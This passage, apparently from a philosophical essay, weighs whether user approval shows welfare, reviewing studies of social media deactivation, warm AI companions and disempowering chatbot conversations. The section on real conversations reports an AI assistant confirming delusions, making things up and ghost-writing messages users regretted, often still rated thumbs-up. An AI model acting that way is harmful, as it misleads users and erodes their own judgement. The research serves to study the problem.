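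Participants who deactivated Facebook spent most of the time they saved in other smartphone apps, and those who deactivated Instagram spent all of it there. The experiment therefore mainly compared these platforms with other apps, and provides little evidence about the effects of spending that time offline. It also included only people willing to deactivate for $25 a week, which excluded those who valued the platforms most. Leaving might have affected them differently.

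Both experiments support judging welfare by how life feels rather than treating continued use as proof of benefit. But the effect in the larger one is so small that a defender of the after-standard can reasonably say that news of distant relatives outweighs it. A defender of the before-standard would point out that neither experiment measured what people wanted before they joined, in many cases years earlier.

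### Clicks, stated preferences and products people wish away

Staying on a platform and clicking on what it shows are weak forms of approval. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares ranking posts by engagement, by date, and by what users say they want to see. It finds that ranking by stated preference could make emotionally charged, divisive content less prominent. People evidently respond to some posts that they say they don't want more of.

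Users' clicks and answers concern the same posts, so the gap between them does not show that anyone's preferences have changed. Defenders of the after-standard can welcome the finding, because their standard concerns what people prefer, and clicks are a poor measure of that.

One weakness of stated preferences is that people may ask for more content from their own political side. The study therefore also tried ranking posts that were hostile to the other side below equally rated posts that were not. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. It didn't override anyone's ratings, but it did require a view about which posts are worse for people, which the ratings did not supply.

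Someone can also approve of using a product and wish it did not exist. Suppose a student rates a month using an app that all her friends use at 5, a month without it while they keep using it at 2, and a month in which nobody has it at 7. She would have to be paid to quit alone, yet she would vote to abolish the app. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with college students in which real money depended on the answers. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, TikTok and Instagram benefited the students. When the researchers included the harm of being a non-user while others keep using the apps, they found a net loss.

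Bursztyn and colleagues found that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they say that people feel compelled to use social media. Both findings could hold even if the platforms had not changed anyone's wants, since the student's two answers come from a single consistent ranking and differ because each compares her present life with a different baseline. If a survey asked only whether she was glad to be on the app, she would say yes.

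The deactivation experiments use the baseline in which one person leaves and her friends stay, so they may understate what users would gain if everyone left together. Allcott and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn that deactivating many users at once could have different effects.

The product trap supports the after-standard in one way, because many students still object to these platforms after years of using them, so their present preferences are enough to count against the product. A defender of the before-standard would worry more about the students who don't object, because some of them might have objected before they started. Both groups also have trouble knowing what life without the apps would be like. A student who has had Instagram since she was twelve has to guess, much as Alice guesses about the life in which she kept her resolution.

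### Wanting an AI companion and liking it

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have more). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to an AI system that acts like a friend. They made the language model Llama-3.1-70B warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a "steering vector", a pattern in the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for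 four weeks.

In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. As the weeks passed, participants felt less understood but sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew somewhat faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more than the others did, after adjustment for what they had wanted at the start. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on this wish a month later.

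Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in well-being between people who used the warm and cold versions. They combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The two versions' effects on emotional health differed by at most 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. A small benefit to social health remains possible, since the estimate was 0.04, with an uncertainty interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

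Comparing conversation topics shows a clearer difference between wanting and welfare. People assigned to emotional conversations ended up wanting future AI companionship 7.5 points more than those assigned to politics, but their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. Because topics were assigned randomly, they probably caused both differences, though the effect on health is small and only just statistically significant.

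The researchers also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting changed during the month.

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Came to want it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not come to want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less resemble the addict in Parfit's example, whose craving grows without giving her any pleasure. For them, "judge by the later preferences" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether to count their wish for another conversation or their opinion of the conversations. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would develop this pattern. They measured wanting as sadness when conversations ended, which rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Some of the pattern may therefore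 be sadness at saying goodbye rather than dependence.

The 45% whose liking and wanting both grew matter more to the dispute about approval, because they are the ones who would say they were glad. An average effect near zero could mean that they gained while others lost, or that they gained nothing and were pleased anyway. Their approval would be misleading only in the second case.

A defender of the before-standard would say that the warm versions created the extra desire for companionship, so satisfying it is no benefit. A hedonist would count the lift in people's mood right after a conversation as a benefit of the warm versions, but would add that this effect also shrank over the month. A defender of the after-standard can reply that people still found the warm versions more engaging on the last day, and that many good things, including most novels, would not change a depression score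 in four weeks. The trial also compared warm AI with cold AI and did not randomly assign anyone to use no AI, so it can't show how either version affected people compared with ordinary life.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also had no group without a chatbot. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than the rest, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that wanting a chatbot is a bad sign.

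People randomly assigned to discuss personal topics with the chatbot ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than people who could talk about anything. However, this comparison adjusts for time spent talking, which the topics also affected. If the result holds, a company could not use low dependence as proof that its users were less lonely. Trust is no better as a sign of welfare, because people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, though, so either could have led to the other.

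### Approval and regret in real conversations

Researchers running a trial have to ask people whether they approve, but users of a commercial chatbot often show it unprompted, by pressing a thumbs-up button or coming back to complain. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used a language model to classify the transcripts so that nobody had to read them.

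They call an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has that potential if a user keeps asking the assistant whether her partner is a bad person and accepts each answer, or has it write every message she sends him. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations.

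Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of those beliefs, and most still held them at the end of the conversation.

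Where users had acted against their own values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the assistant wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the researchers often identified these cases by the regret itself, so the low ratings are partly a result of how they selected the conversations and don't show that people generally give bad ratings when a chatbot leads them to betray their values. Someone who sent a message she didn't mean and was pleased with the reply would probably not have been counted.

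Regret also depends on how things turned out. Many of these messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and a user who regrets one might have thought the same words sounded just like her if her partner had answered warmly. Her regret is still useful evidence, because it shows that she can judge what the assistant did from her own point of view.

The absence of regret is much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users end up worse off by some independent measure. Ten of those 100 express regret, and so do 9 of the other 900. Just over half of the 19 who express regret are therefore worse off. Among the 981 who express none, 90 are worse off, or about 9%, which is barely below the 10% among all users. A company that hears few complaints has therefore learned very little about whether its users are worse off, particularly if its product can affect whether people complain.

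Sharma and colleagues found no one in the December sample whose value judgements had demonstrably been distorted, but their method required the user to recognise the problem within the same conversation. It could not detect a case like Alice's, because someone who had come to hold new values would see no problem to report. They compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

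Different standards explain different parts of these results. The idealised standard best explains the cases of false belief, because a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him would presumably withdraw his thumbs-up if he knew they were not. The user who wishes she had listened to her intuition is appealing to her judgement from before the assistant advised her, as the before-standard would. Her regret also counts against the advice by the after-standard, provided we wait until she has seen the reply. Someone who defends judging by present approval can say that some people like to be told what to do, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. But they also cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI system but were no better off for it.

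If developers train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, they may teach it to produce more of these conversations. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to score a chatbot's answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering replies, it should have chosen them more often as the sets grew, but their share barely changed. This result is better than the raw ratings suggested, but the preference model also did not reliably discourage disempowering replies, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones.

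### What would settle the dispute

None of these studies followed the same people's approval and welfare from before they first used a system until well after they stopped. A new study could do this by extending the year-long experiment described earlier, in which researchers assign people to different versions of a feed or chatbot and track what they want. The researchers would also record how much people like the system, whether they are glad to have used it, and how they are doing by measures that don't depend on either. Those measures could include mood at random moments with the app closed, sleep, and how often participants see friends, which the friends could confirm.

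Cheerful people tend to rate everything higher, so finding that people who approve are also doing well would not be enough to treat approval as a sign of welfare. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use a drug's effect on cholesterol to predict its effect on heart attacks. To trust the prediction, they need trials showing that treatments which lower cholesterol more also prevent more heart attacks. Likewise, researchers could compare several versions of a chatbot and check whether the versions that raise approval most also improve welfare most. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a small test of this kind. The AI's warmth changed how much people liked it and wanted more of it, but not how they were doing, which counts against using either liking or wanting as a stand-in for welfare over a month.

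A longer test would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. It would need fewer if researchers adjusted for how participants were doing at the start. In a test of a social platform, whole universities or schools should lose access together, because people who leave alone are still left out.

Before the year starts, researchers could also ask participants to write down what would make them say it had gone badly, such as hardly seeing their friends or giving up an instrument. These answers would preserve the earlier standpoint, since the system can't alter them. Researchers would then ask participants whether they are glad during the year, at its end, and some months after they lose access. If approval fades and mood improves once people are away from the system, approval during use was a poor sign of welfare.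 If approval lasts, and people are also doing better by the independent measures and by what they wrote at the start, defenders of the after-standard will have the evidence they need.

Some participants might still be glad months later even though they feel no better and have lost what they said they most wanted to keep. The study could measure how common such participants are and whether one version of the chatbot produces more of them than another. It could not show that they are wrong to be glad, because that depends on what welfare is, which people disagree about.
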